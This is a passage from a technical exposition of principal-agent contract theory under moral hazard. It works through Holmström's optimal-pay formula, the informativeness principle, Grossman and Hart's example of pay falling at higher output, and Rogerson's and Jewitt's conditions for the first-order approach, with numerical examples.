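and the best effort satisfies 4a³ + 2λa = 1. With λ = 1/2, effort is 1/2 and pay is (1/4 + x/2)². If the principal could observe effort, the a⁴ term would disappear. Effort would then be 1, and pay would be a flat 1/4.

| Running time | Pay | Principal's share | Chance of running longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 14% |
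| 2 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.06 | −0.06 | 0.25% |

The second-best contract pays the first-best wage when the machine runs for its expected time, where the score is zero. Nearly two-thirds of machines break down sooner, so Holmstrom's contract imposes frequent, small penalties and pays rare, large bonuses for long runs. Past a running time of 1.5, which 5% of machines reach, each further unit of time raises pay by more than one unit, so the principal would be better off if the machine broke down.

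The contract is curved partly because of the agent's utility function. If the repairman had logarithmic utility, 1/u′(w) would equal w, and pay would be linear in running time. Holmström noted that other examples produce concave contracts or contracts with two peaks. In his Nobel lecture, he criticized the model for how sensitive the contract's shape is to such details, because employers use piece rates in jobs whose likelihood ratios are unlikely to have the same shape.

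The first-order approach is valid in this example because the agent's expected utility from effort e under the contract is 1/2 + e − e², which has a single peak at e = 1/2.

Holmström put the value of the objective at 3/4 in the first best and 9/16 in the second best. Because λ stays fixed, the agent's utility rises from 0 in the first best to 3/4 in the second best. A comparison at equal utility is easier to interpret. If the principal could observe effort but had to leave the agent with a utility of 3/4, it would ask for an effort of about 0.76 and make an expected profit of 0.32, compared with 0.19 when effort is hidden.

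### Good news for every prior

Milgrom noted that economists had no formal way to describe good news, and he defined it by its effect on beliefs. An observation x is more favourable than an observation y if, for every prior belief about effort that leaves some doubt, the belief after seeing x strictly dominates the belief after seeing y in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Even if two observers begin with very different beliefs about the agent's effort, both will therefore expect more effort after seeing x than after seeing y.

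He proved that x is more favourable than y exactly when, for every pair of efforts a′ > a,

f(x, a′) f(y, a) > f(x, a) f(y, a′).

To see that the inequality is necessary, take an observer who thinks a and a′ are equally likely. After any observation, the observer's odds on a′ equal the likelihood ratio, so x gives better odds than y only if the inequality holds.

For the other direction, let t be any effort level, and let the prior be any that gives positive probability both to effort at or below t and to effort above t. The inequality holds for every a up to t and every a′ above t. Averaging it over a′ and then over a, using the prior, shows that the odds of effort at or below t are lower after x than after y. This is true at every such t, so the distribution of effort after x dominates the distribution after y.

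A family therefore has the strict MLRP exactly when every higher output is more favourable than every lower one. If the property fails for some pair of outputs, then under some prior the higher output does not improve the observer's opinion in this sense. Milgrom also considered a weaker definition that requires only second-order dominance, so that only risk-averse decision-makers have to prefer the belief after x, and it leads to the same inequality.

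Two further results make the definition useful when the evidence is not a single precise number. First, if an observer can rank any two signals by how favourable they are, the signals have a numerical summary that keeps all the information about effort and has the strict MLRP. A principal could then reduce sales reports and customer letters to one score. Second, learning that output lies in a higher band is better news than learning that it lies in a lower one, so the ranking still holds when the principal sees only grades.

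Under the MLRP, the score never falls as output rises. Because μ is positive, the right side of Holmström's formula never falls either. For a risk-averse agent, 1/u′(w) increases with w, so pay never falls as output rises. Milgrom added that the argument requires diminishing returns to effort, a condition missing from Holmström's analysis. If the principal is risk-neutral, pay crosses the flat wage ŵ once, from below.

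Higher effort can raise output without making optimal pay rise with output. In Milgrom's example, the agent chooses an effort between 0 and 0.9, and output is effort plus noise that is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every increase in effort raises output, whatever the noise. But an output of 1.0 can only come from zero effort and noise of 1, while an output of 0.1 can only come from an effort of 0.1 and noise of 0. The principal can therefore work out effort exactly from output, and optimal pay can be lower at 1.0 than at 0.1.

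Holmström's lecture has a less extreme case, in which output has one hump for bad times and another for good times. Suppose the humps are normal with standard deviation 0.2. They centre on 0 and 1 under low effort, and on 0.5 and 1.5 under high effort. An output of 0.5 is then 11 times as likely under high effort as under low effort, while an output of 1 is 11 times as likely under low effort as under high effort. A principal following the formula pays more for 0.5 than for 1, because the higher output suggests that times were good and the agent slacked.

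### A contract for three outcomes

With only two effort levels there is one incentive constraint, so the principal does not need the first-order approach. The formula becomes

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)].

In the rising example from the first section, low, middling and high output have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under low effort and 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45 under high effort. Suppose the agent's utility from pay w is √w, minus 6 if effort is high, and his reservation utility is 20.

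With this utility function, 1/u′(w) = 2√w, so the agent's utility from pay is linear in the bracket [1 − f_L/f_H]. The bracket has mean zero under high effort, and average utility must be 20 + 6 = 26, so utility is 26 + B[1 − f_L/f_H] for some B. The incentive constraint requires B times the bracket's variance under high effort, 0.596, to equal 6, so B = 10.07.

| Output | 1 − f_L/f_H | Utility from pay | Wage |
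|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −1.50 | 10.9 | 119 |
| Middling | 0.14 | 27.4 | 753 |
| High | 0.56 | 31.6 | 998 |

Expected pay is 736. If the principal could observe effort, it would pay a flat 26² = 676, so hidden effort costs it 60. An agent on a flat wage of 400 will make low effort, so the principal should induce high effort only if this raises the expected value of output by more than 336. In the first best, a gain of more than 276 would be enough. If the gain is between 276 and 336, the principal settles for low effort, though it would pay for high effort if it could observe it.

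The wages do not depend on the money value of the three outputs. Holmström makes the general point in his slides that, for a risk-neutral principal, output matters to the contract only as a signal of effort.

The best contract sets a different wage for each of the three outputs, and this is the main difference from the tests in the first section. A Neyman–Pearson test uses only whether the likelihood ratio is above a cutoff. The contract with a risk-averse agent also uses the size of the ratio, because each further unit of utility the principal provides at the same output costs more than the last. The principal therefore does better to spread rewards and penalties over many outputs in proportion to the evidence than to concentrate them on a few.

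A threshold scheme with a well-placed cutoff can come close to the best contract. If the principal pays the same agent 100 for low output and 900 for anything better, the agent accepts and works hard, and expected pay is 740, only about 4 more than under the best contract. If the principal pays a bonus only for high output, the wages have to be 231 and 1,537, and expected pay is 819. The second scheme costs more because it treats middling output like low output, although middling output is slightly good evidence of effort and low output is strong evidence against it.

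Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, observe that optimal pay in the standard model always rises with output. They find this puzzling because sales staff, authors and managers often receive a fixed sum up to some level of performance. In their model, a floor on pay keeps it flat at low output, and at higher output pay follows Holmström's formula.

Pay can be flat over part of the range, even without a floor, if the likelihood ratio is flat there. With the Laplace noise of the previous section, the score is −1 below the mean and +1 above it, so Holmström's formula gives one wage below the mean and a higher wage above it. A risk-averse agent may therefore face a threshold scheme under the MLRP, but only where the likelihood ratio changes in steps. If the agent is risk-neutral, 1/u′(w) is constant and the formula no longer determines how pay varies.

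### When another signal is worth using

Suppose the principal also observes a second signal y, such as a supervisor's report or the output of a neighbouring farm. Nothing in the derivation changes except that the density now covers both signals:

1/u′(w(x, y)) = λ + μ f_a(x, y, a)/f(x, y, a).

Pay should depend on y exactly when the score depends on y. If the score depends only on x at every effort level, the joint density splits into two factors,

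f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) h(x, a),

and effort appears only in the factor without y. Output x then already contains everything that the pair reveals about effort. In statistical terms, x is a sufficient statistic. Holmstrom concluded that an additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about effort beyond what output provides. This is the informativeness principle, which Steven Shavell also reached independently in 1979.

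An uninformative signal y is useless for setting pay. If wages vary with y at a given output x, the principal can replace them with a single wage that gives the agent the same average utility. The agent's incentives do not change, because y does not depend on effort once x is known. The agent is risk-averse and now bears less risk, so the principal can pay less on average. The same argument shows that the principal should never add a lottery to pay.

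If y is informative, the principal can improve on the best contract that ignores it. At a given output, some values of y have a higher score than others. The principal raises pay slightly for those values and lowers it slightly for the rest, keeping the agent's average utility at that output the same. If the change is small, the cost of the extra risk is negligible compared with the gain in incentive, which is valuable because μ is positive. This is true however noisy the signal is. Holmstrom's proof assumes that the agent has a unique best effort and that only small changes in effort need to be considered. Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, found that the usual conditions for the second assumption fail when the principal observes more than one relevant signal.

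Even a weak signal can be useful. In the three-outcome example, suppose a supervisor looks in once and reports whether the agent is busy. The agent appears busy with probability 0.6 if it works hard and 0.5 if it shirks, whatever the output. Using this report in the best contract lowers the cost of hidden effort from 60.4 to 54.3. After low output, the agent earns 262 with a good report and 46 with a bad one. After high output, the report affects pay less, and the wages are 1,005 and 901.

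This suggests that the supervisor need not visit every time. Holmström pointed out that a principal can save money by investigating only when output is poor. If the supervisor visits only after low output, the cost of hidden effort is 55.5. The principal then gets 80% of the benefit of the reports, with the supervisor visiting only one time in five.

Holmström's repairman gains in the same way from knowing which part failed. Suppose the machine has a second component that the repairman cannot influence, whose life is also exponentially distributed. If the repairman's own component fails at time x, the score is (x − a)/a², as before. If the other component fails at time x, the score is x/a², which is never negative, so the failure never counts against the repairman. At the same x, the repairman should therefore earn more when the other component fails.

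Suppose both components have an average life of 1/2 and λ is still 1/2. When the principal cannot tell which part failed, the best contract that induces this effort pays (2x)², which averages 0.5. When the principal can tell, the best contract pays x² if the repairman's component failed and (1/2 + x)² if the other did, which averages 0.375. If effort were visible, the principal would pay 0.25, so knowing which part failed halves the extra pay due to hidden effort, from 0.25 to 0.125.

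The principle also justifies ignoring information that looks relevant. Suppose a driver's care changes the chance of an accident but not the damage it does. Once an accident has happened, the size of the loss gives no further evidence of how carefully the driver drove. The score is therefore the same for every accident, and the driver should be equally well off after each one. A risk-neutral insurer can arrange this by paying the whole loss less a fixed deductible.

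A signal can be informative about effort without measuring anything the agent controls. Neighbouring farms' harvests reflect the weather, which makes it easier to infer a farmer's effort from the farmer's own harvest. This is the argument for relative performance evaluation, which adjusts pay for how others in the same circumstances did. Holmström warned in his lecture that the adjustment can backfire when the agent has other choices to make. Removing every effect of the oil price from oil executives' pay, for example, would distort their investment decisions.

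The informativeness principle does not determine how much a signal is worth, and an informative signal may not be worth its price. In Mirrlees's normal example, output alone lets the principal get arbitrarily close to the first best, so even perfect observation of effort adds almost nothing. Holmström expected signals that cause more variation in the score to be more valuable, but thought this hard to formalise. With square-root utility, the relationship is exact. In the three-outcome example, the cost of hidden effort is 6² divided by the variance of 1 − f_L/f_H, so doubling the variance halves the cost.

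For other utility functions, the variance alone is not enough to rank signals. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, traces later attempts to do so, including a 1995 result by Kim that generalises the informativeness principle to signals whose likelihood ratios are more spread out. Holmstrom had believed in 1979 that the only general comparison was the one the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1951, which ranks one signal above another if the second is a scrambled version of the first, but leaves many pairs of signals unranked.

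Xia finds a less demanding criterion than Blackwell's for problems in which effort does not change the agent's attitude to risk. In his model, effort affects a true outcome that the principal cannot contract on, and pay depends on a noisy measure of it. Each bonus scheme with payments between 0 and 1 gives a list of the agent's expected bonuses, one for each true outcome. One measure is at least as cheap as another in every such problem if and only if its schemes can produce every list that the other's can. With two true outcomes, this criterion is the same as Blackwell's. With more than two, it can rank measures that Blackwell's leaves unranked, but only if some possible readings are redundant.

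## Grossman and Hart: when higher output earns less, 1983

Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, kept a separate constraint for every effort level the agent might choose, because a contract that deters small changes in effort may not deter large ones. They found that the principal may also have to discourage the agent from working harder than intended, and that the cheapest way to do so can be to pay less for higher output, even under the MLRP.

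### Cost first, then effort

Suppose output takes one of n values, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, and effort a produces output xᵢ with probability pᵢ(a) > 0. The principal is risk-neutral, so it judges pay by its average. Let B(a) be the average output from effort a, and C(a) the average pay under the cheapest contract that makes a the agent's best choice. As in the previous section, the principal first finds C(a) for each effort, then chooses the effort that maximises B(a) − C(a).

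A flat wage is the cheapest contract that gets the agent to choose the easiest effort level. If two effort levels give the same output probabilities, no pay schedule will make the agent choose the harder one, so its C(a) is infinite.

The first step is awkward when the principal chooses wages. If each of two wage schedules induces effort a, their average may not, because the agent's utility is not linear in money. Grossman and Hart therefore let the principal choose the utilities vᵢ = u(wᵢ) instead, the change of variable that Holmström later used in his slides. With h(v) again the wage that gives utility v, the cheapest way to induce effort a* is to minimise

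Σ pᵢ(a*) h(vᵢ)

subject to

Σ pᵢ(a*) vᵢ − c(a*) ≥ U₀,

Σ pᵢ(a*) vᵢ − c(a*) ≥ Σ pᵢ(a) vᵢ − c(a) for every other effort a.

Every constraint is now linear in the utilities, so if two lists of utilities satisfy them all, the average of the lists does too. Because the agent is risk-averse, h is convex, so the average list costs no more than the average cost of the two lists. The problem is therefore a convex programme, in which any local minimum is a global minimum. A list that satisfies the first-order conditions gives the cheapest contract.

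The method requires the agent to rank money gambles the same way at every effort level. Grossman and Hart allow utility of the form K(a)u(w) − c(a), in which effort can also scale the value of money. Stole notes that the participation constraint may then be slack, because giving the agent more than its reservation utility can make incentives cheaper to provide. From here on, K(a) equals 1 and the constraint binds.

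### A multiplier for each tempting effort

Attach a multiplier λ to the participation constraint and a multiplier μⱼ ≥ 0 to the constraint that rules out effort aⱼ. The first-order condition for vᵢ is

1/u′(wᵢ) = λ + Σⱼ μⱼ [1 − pᵢ(aⱼ)/pᵢ(a*)].

With only one alternative effort, this is the two-effort formula of the previous section. With more, each alternative aⱼ has its own term, but μⱼ is positive only if the agent is indifferent between a* and aⱼ. The terms for all other alternatives are zero.

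Under the MLRP, the direction of each term depends on whether the tempting effort aⱼ is more or less costly than a*. If aⱼ is less costly, the ratio pᵢ(aⱼ)/pᵢ(a*) never rises with output, so the bracket never falls. If aⱼ is more costly, the ratio never falls, so the bracket never rises. Rewarding high output deters slacking but also makes extra effort more attractive. Pay rises with output if only less costly efforts tempt the agent, but it can fall at some outputs if a more costly effort does too.

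The MLRP is therefore enough when there are only two effort levels, or when the principal wants the hardest effort, because in both cases the principal has no harder effort to discourage.

The extra terms also weaken Holmström's informativeness principle. Suppose a supervisor's report helps to distinguish a* only from an effort that does not tempt the agent. The report carries information about effort, but the principal has no use for it because it changes none of the terms that affect pay. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the principle may not apply when the first-order approach is invalid.

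### The example with three outputs

Grossman and Hart showed how pay can fall as output rises, using an example with three effort levels and three outputs. The agent's utility from a wage w is the cube root of 3w. Its disutility from low, middle and high effort is 0, 0.449 and 0.772, and its reservation utility is 0.464. The table shows the cheapest contract for middle effort, with λ = 1.25 and incentive-constraint multipliers of 2 for low effort and 1 for high effort.

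| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, low effort | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Probability, middle effort | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability, high effort | 1/12 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Term for low effort | −2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Term for high effort | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 1/u′(w) | 0 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Wage | 0 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The probabilities have the MLRP, yet the agent earns less for x₃ than for x₂. Moving from low to middle effort costs the agent 0.449, while moving from middle to high effort costs only another 0.323 and doubles the chance of x₃. If the principal paid more for x₃, the agent would choose high effort instead of middle effort.

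This shows that pay dips in the cheapest contract for middle effort. The second-best contract has this dip only if the principal also wants middle effort. Grossman and Hart wrote that it was easy to find outputs x₁ < x₂ < x₃ for which the principal would want it, but Monahan and Vemuri (1987), in *Monotonicity of Second-Best Optimal Contracts*, proved that no such outputs exist.

The cheapest contracts that induce low, middle and high effort cost the principal 0.033, 0.571 and 0.743 on average. Moving from low to middle effort therefore costs 0.538, and moving from middle to high costs another 0.172. The first move raises the chance of reaching x₂ by 1/3 and the chance of reaching x₃ by 1/4. The second raises them by 1/4 and 1/3. However the three outputs are spaced, the first move adds at most 4/3 as much expected output as the second. If the second move adds no more than the 0.172 it costs,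 the first adds at most 0.229, which is less than the 0.538 it costs. The principal therefore always does better with low or high effort than with middle effort.

### What Monahan and Vemuri proved

Monahan and Vemuri then showed that no choice of numbers could correct the example, because with three outputs and any finite number of efforts, the MLRP guarantees that the second-best contract never pays less for higher output.

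Their proof uses the fact that if pay dips as output rises, the agent must be indifferent between the intended effort, an easier one and a harder one. The principal could therefore keep the same contract and have the agent choose either of the other two. If the intended effort is the principal's best choice, the principal's average share under that contract, x − w, must be at least as large with that effort as with either of the others.

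In Grossman and Hart's example, pay falls from x₂ to x₃, so the principal's share rises between those outputs. The share must fall from x₁ to x₂, because otherwise the principal would prefer high effort. For middle effort to be at least as good for the principal as low and high effort, that fall must be at most 3/4 of the later rise and also at least 4/3 of it, which is impossible. Monahan and Vemuri derived the same kind of contradiction for every set of three-output probabilities with the MLRP, including cases where middling output would earn the least.

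They thought the result would extend to any finite number of outputs, but left this as a conjecture.

### A dip with four outputs

An example with four outputs shows that the conjecture is false. The agent is the one from the previous section, with utility √w from pay and a reservation utility of 20. Low, medium and high effort reduce the agent's utility by 0, 5 and 7. The product is worth 0 if it fails and 840, 850 or 860 otherwise.

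| Value of output | 0 | 840 | 850 | 860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, low effort | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Probability, medium effort | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability, high effort | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Bracket for low effort | −3 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Bracket for high effort | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| Wage that induces medium effort | 159 | 574 | 789 | 734 |

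The MLRP holds for every pair of efforts. The wages satisfy the first-order condition with λ = 50 and multipliers of 9.2 for low effort and 3.2 for high effort. They give the agent a utility of 20 at every effort level. Because the problem is a convex programme, this is the cheapest contract for medium effort.

| Effort | Average output | Cheapest average pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 505.8 | 400.0 | 105.8 |
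| Medium | 765.0 | 644.9 | 120.1 |
| High | 847.8 | 731.7 | 116.1 |

Here the principal does want medium effort, so the second-best contract pays 789 for an output of 850 and 734 for an output of 860. Medium effort is worthwhile because it cuts the chance of failure from 40% to 10%. High effort would cut it by only another nine percentage points, and the extra output would not cover the extra pay. The three working versions of the product are close in value, but they provide very different evidence about effort. With three outputs, the principal's gains and the evidence of effort are too closely tied for higher output to earn less.

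Grossman and Hart's own numbers also become a valid counterexample if pay depends on something other than the principal's gain. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are grades from an inspection, and low, middle and high effort are worth 0, 0.6 and 0.7 to the principal. Profits are then −0.033, 0.029 and −0.043, so the principal chooses middle effort and pays less for the top grade than for the one below it.

Ke and Ryan (2017), in *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach*, still cite the uncorrected example as proof that the MLRP doesn't guarantee that pay rises with output when there are finitely many outputs. They also cite Monahan and Vemuri (1996), *Monotone second-best optimal contracts*. The conclusion is right, but the original example doesn't establish it. Ke and Ryan's own theorem shows that pay does rise with output when output can take any value in an interval, under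 other technical assumptions.

A dip is also hard to enforce, because an agent who can throw output away would turn 860 into 850 and collect the higher wage. Stole points out that in such cases the contract has to make pay rise with output, regardless of how output relates to effort. In the laboratory experiments in *The monotonicity puzzle* (Brosig, Lukas and Riechmann, 2010), principals seldom chose a contract with a dip, even though it was more profitable for them.

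### What holds for any number of outputs

Without assuming the MLRP, Grossman and Hart could rule out only extreme shapes for the pay schedule. Dean's lecture slides, *G5212* (2017), list their results for a principal who wants more than the least costly effort. Neither the agent's pay nor the principal's share can fall across the whole range of outputs. For at least one pair of outputs, the higher one must also earn the agent strictly more and leave the principal with no less.

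With only two outputs there is only one such pair, so these results fix the shape of the contract:

w₂ = w₁ + s(x₂ − x₁), with 0 < s ≤ 1.

With two possible outputs, the agent receives a bonus for success, and the bonus is never larger than the extra output. With three or more, there must be some pair of outputs for which both the agent and the principal do better at the higher one, but it could be any pair, and pay can fall elsewhere. In the four-output example, the agent earns 415 more and the principal is 425 better off when the product is worth 840 rather than nothing, so the contract meets this requirement even though pay falls at the highest output.

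Hart and Holmstrom give a related limit for the model with two effort levels and continuous output. The slope of pay, averaged over outputs under the intended effort, must lie between zero and one. They add that this is about all one can say, since the evidence about effort can vary with output in almost any way.

### Conditions that restore rising pay

To rule out a dip, it is enough to ensure that the agent is never tempted by a harder effort. Grossman and Hart did this by combining the MLRP with a version of the convexity of the distribution function condition (CDFC). Let Pᵢ(a) be the chance of output at or below xᵢ, and suppose effort a* costs the agent the same as tossing a weighted coin between an easier effort aₗ and a harder effort aₕ, with probability θ of aₕ. The condition is

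Pᵢ(a*) ≤ θPᵢ(aₕ) + (1 − θ)Pᵢ(aₗ) at every output xᵢ.

In other words, steady effort gives at least as good a chance of exceeding any given output as a gamble between high and low effort with the same average cost. This is a form of diminishing returns.

Dean's proof starts by leaving out every effort harder than a*. The agent can then deviate only to easier efforts, so under the MLRP the cheapest contract never pays less for higher output. The agent must be indifferent between a* and some easier effort aₗ, since otherwise the cheapest contract would be a flat wage, which would induce the easiest effort.

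Suppose that under this contract the agent would prefer some harder effort aₕ. Then the coin toss between aₗ and aₕ is better for the agent than a*, because aₗ is as good as a* and aₕ is better. But by the CDFC, a* gives at least as good a chance of exceeding every output for the same average effort cost. Since pay never falls with output, a* must be at least as good as the coin toss, which is a contradiction. So the agent never prefers a harder effort, and the contract remains the cheapest when the principal takes harder efforts into account.

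The four-output example violates the condition. If the agent chooses high effort with probability 5/7 and low effort otherwise, the average effort cost is 5, the same as for medium effort. This mixture produces an output of 850 or more 71% of the time, compared with 60% for medium effort. A contract that rewards such outputs heavily will therefore make either high or low effort more attractive than medium effort.

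Grossman and Hart's other route to rising pay is the spanning condition, under which each effort's distribution is a mixture of the same two fixed distributions:

pᵢ(a) = t(a) pᵢᴴ + (1 − t(a)) pᵢᴸ, with t(a) between 0 and 1.

Harder effort puts more weight t(a) on pᴴ, the better of the two output distributions. Hart and Holmstrom observe that an agent with only two actions can already produce such mixtures by choosing between the actions at random.

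Under this condition, the term for each alternative effort aⱼ becomes

μⱼ [t(a*) − t(aⱼ)] (pᵢᴴ − pᵢᴸ)/pᵢ(a*).

Output enters every term through the same expression, (pᵢᴴ − pᵢᴸ)/pᵢ(a*). If the agent is tempted by a harder effort, the total weight on this expression is smaller, which flattens pay without creating a dip. The total weight must be positive, because otherwise harder effort would not raise the agent's expected utility from pay, and the agent would choose the least costly effort. Pay therefore rises with pᵢᴴ/pᵢᴸ, so if that ratio never falls as output rises, pay never falls either.

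## When it is enough to rule out small changes in effort, 1985 to 2017

Holmström's first-order approach requires only that a small change in effort does not help the agent. A contract can meet this condition even though the agent prefers some distant effort level. The best-known assumptions that rule this out combine the MLRP with diminishing returns to effort.

### Where the shortcut goes wrong

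Mirrlees gave the first counterexample in his 1975 paper. The principal sets a number w, the agent picks a number z, and the agent's payoff is

w e^(−(z+1)²) + e^(−(z−1)²).

The principal's payoff is −(z − 1)² − (w − 2)², which is highest at z = 1 and w = 2. The example is abstract, with no output and no noise. Kirkegaard (2012), in *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems*, suggests thinking of w as a bonus and of e^(−(z+1)²) as roughly the chance of earning it.

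Plotted against z, the agent's payoff has one hill near z = −1, with a height of about w, and another near z = 1, with a height of about 1. Setting the slope to zero gives

w = e^(4z) (1 − z)/(1 + z).

For any w between about 0.35 and 2.9, three values of z satisfy this equation: two local maxima of the agent's payoff and the local minimum between them. The first-order approach lets the principal choose whichever of the three it prefers. The principal picks z = 0.895 and w = 1.99, which would give it a payoff of −0.01, close to its ideal. But at w = 1.99 the agent prefers the other maximum, z = −0.98, where its own payoff is 2.01 instead of 1.04 and the principal's is −3.9.

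The true optimum is w = 1, where the two hills are equally high and the agent is willing to choose z = 0.957, the top of the right-hand hill. At any higher w, the agent moves to the other hill. The principal's payoff is −1.00, and it would rise with a slightly higher w if the agent stayed on the same hill. The true optimum is therefore not a solution of the simplified problem, so the principal could not find it by solving that problem and discarding the bad solutions.

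The first-order approach can even select a local minimum of the agent's payoff. *A general solution method for moral hazard problems* (Ke and Ryan, 2018) gives an example in which the principal sets z and the agent chooses an action a. The agent's payoff is −za − (a² − 1)², and the principal's is za − 2a². One solution of the first-order approach is z = 3/2 and a = 1/2, but the agent would then gain by choosing a slightly higher or lower action.

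Neither example has an output distribution, so neither bears on the MLRP. Kirkegaard's simpler counterexample does. A product fails or succeeds, and is worth 5 or 9.4 to the principal. Effort a costs the agent a, can go up to 2/3, and gives a chance of success

p(a) = a + (a² − a³)/2.

The agent's utility from a wage is the square root of the wage, and the agent's reservation utility is 2. The chance of success always rises with effort, which is all the MLRP requires when there are two outcomes. The first-order approach gives an effort of 0.464, with wages of 4.03 for failure and 8.31 for success.

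| Effort | Chance of success | Agent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.007 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.996 |
| 0.464 | 0.52 | 2.000 |
| 0.667 | 0.74 | 1.989 |

The agent does best by making no effort and collecting the wage for failure. The principal expects a profit of 1.03 but gets 0.97, less than the 1.00 it could have earned by paying a flat wage of 4 and expecting no effort.

The cause is the shape of p. Up to an effort of 1/3, each extra unit of effort raises the chance of success by more than the one before. An agent who chooses at random between no effort and an effort of 1/2 can therefore succeed more often, at the same average cost, than one who always works at a level in between. No contract can make the agent choose those intermediate levels. Kirkegaard shows that the first-order approach still works here if the principal first excludes them, leaving zero and everything from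 1/2 up. The best contract then induces an effort of 1/2 with wages of 4 and 8.35, for a profit just below the 1.03 that the faulty contract seemed to offer. The same method works whenever Grossman and Hart's spanning condition holds.

### Rogerson's theorem

Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, proved that the shortcut is valid if the distribution of output has both the MLRP and the CDFC. Mirrlees had stated the result in the 1970s, but his proof had a gap. In its continuous form, the CDFC requires F(x, a), the chance of output at or below x, to be convex in a at every x:

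F_aa(x, a) ≥ 0.

Effort thus improves the chance of exceeding any given output at a decreasing rate. Kirkegaard's p breaks this condition at low effort.

Suppose for the moment that pay never falls as output rises. Write v(x) for the agent's utility from pay at output x and x̄ for the highest possible output. Integration by parts turns the agent's expected utility into

v(x̄) − ∫ v′(x) F(x, a) dx − c(a).

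In words, the agent starts with the utility from the top wage and loses each step in the pay schedule with the probability of falling short of it. Effort now enters only through F and c. Differentiating twice with respect to effort gives

−∫ v′(x) F_aa(x, a) dx − c″(a).

Because v′ and F_aa are never negative, neither is the integral, and if the cost of effort is convex, the whole expression is at most zero. Expected utility is then concave in effort, so it is highest where its slope is zero, and a contract that deters small changes in effort also deters large ones.

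The argument holds even if pay isn't smooth. Any pay schedule that never falls is a sum of bonuses, each for clearing some cutoff. Under the CDFC, the chance of clearing each cutoff is concave in effort, so expected pay is too.

The remaining step is to show that pay never falls as output rises. Holmström's formula and the MLRP guarantee this if the multiplier μ is positive. But as Stole points out, Holmström's proof that μ is positive assumed that the agent's effort was a best choice, so a proof of the first-order approach that uses this result is circular.

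Rogerson got round this by weakening the equation to an inequality. He let the principal use any contract under which a little more effort would not hurt the agent:

∫ v(x) f_a(x, a) dx − c′(a) ≥ 0.

The multiplier on such an inequality cannot be negative, whatever the agent's best choice is. Holmström's formula still describes the solution, so under the MLRP pay never falls as output rises.

The solution must also satisfy the original equation. It does if the multiplier is positive, because a constraint with a positive multiplier holds exactly. If the multiplier is zero, pay serves only to share risk. A risk-neutral principal would then pay a flat wage, under which more effort hurts the agent. That violates the inequality, so the multiplier cannot be zero in this case. A risk-averse principal would let pay rise with output by less than one for one, so its own share would also rise and it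 would gain from more effort. The inequality ensures that more effort does not hurt the agent. If the agent also gained, the principal would have asked for more effort, so the agent's gain must be exactly zero.

The solution therefore has rising pay and satisfies the equation, so by the CDFC the agent chooses the intended effort. The principal selected this contract from a larger set that includes every contract actually available. Since this contract is itself available, it is the best of the available ones.

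When the principal is risk-neutral, the circularity is easier to avoid. Georgiadis gives a short proof that μ is positive without assuming that the agent's effort is a best choice, and Jewitt also proves it without that assumption. Multiplying Holmström's formula by the agent's utility from pay and averaging over outputs shows that μc′(a) equals the covariance between u(w) and 1/u′(w). Both rise with the wage, so the covariance is positive, and so is μ.

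### Which distributions pass

Rogerson credits his example to Steven Matthews. Output lies between 0 and 1, and *F*(*x*, *a*) = *x*^*a*. The score is 1/*a* + ln *x*, which rises with *x*, and *F*_*aa* = *x*^*a* (ln *x*)², which is never negative. If *a* is a whole number, output has the same distribution as the highest of *a* independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. The chance of getting above 0.9 is 10% with one draw, 19% with two and 27% with three.

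Stole offers F(x, a) = x^(1/(1−a)), for a between 0 and 1, as a further example, but it violates the CDFC. The chance of output at or below 1/2 is 0.5 at zero effort and 0.25 at a = 0.5, so convexity requires at most 0.375 at a = 0.25, but the chance there is 0.40. This is Matthews's family with effort measured on a different scale. The MLRP depends only on which effort is higher, so rescaling effort cannot affect it, but the CDFC depends on the scale. Rogerson measured effort by its disutility to the agent, so the chance of falling short must be convex in that disutility.

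The exponential distribution, which Holmström used for his repairman, has the MLRP but not the CDFC. With mean a,

F_aa(x, a) = (x/a³)(2 − x/a) e^(−x/a),

which is negative whenever x is above 2a. As the mean running time goes from 1 to 1.5 to 2, the chance of running past 4 goes from 1.8% to 6.9% to 13.5%, so the second step helps more than the first. If the repairman earned a bonus only for very long runs, there would be increasing returns to effort over this range, and Rogerson's argument would break down.

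Yet Holmström's contract for the repairman is correct. Under that contract, the agent's utility from pay is linear in running time, so its expected value depends only on the average running time. That average is a, so effort has constant returns, and the places where F_aa is negative exactly offset those where it is positive. Because the cost of effort is convex, the agent's expected payoff is concave in effort. The CDFC guarantees this concavity for every rising contract, including ones that put all the reward on the longest running times. The principal did not want to use such a contract here, so the condition was unnecessary.

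### Jewitt's objections and his alternative

Jewitt (1988) criticized Rogerson's conditions because they fail when the principal observes more than one relevant signal, and because hardly any distribution in the statistics textbooks satisfies the CDFC.

The second complaint is most serious for the usual model, in which output is effort plus noise. If the noise has density g, then F_aa(x, a) = g′(x − a), so the CDFC requires g to rise over its whole range, which makes the highest noise value the most likely. Normal noise violates this condition at every output above the mean.

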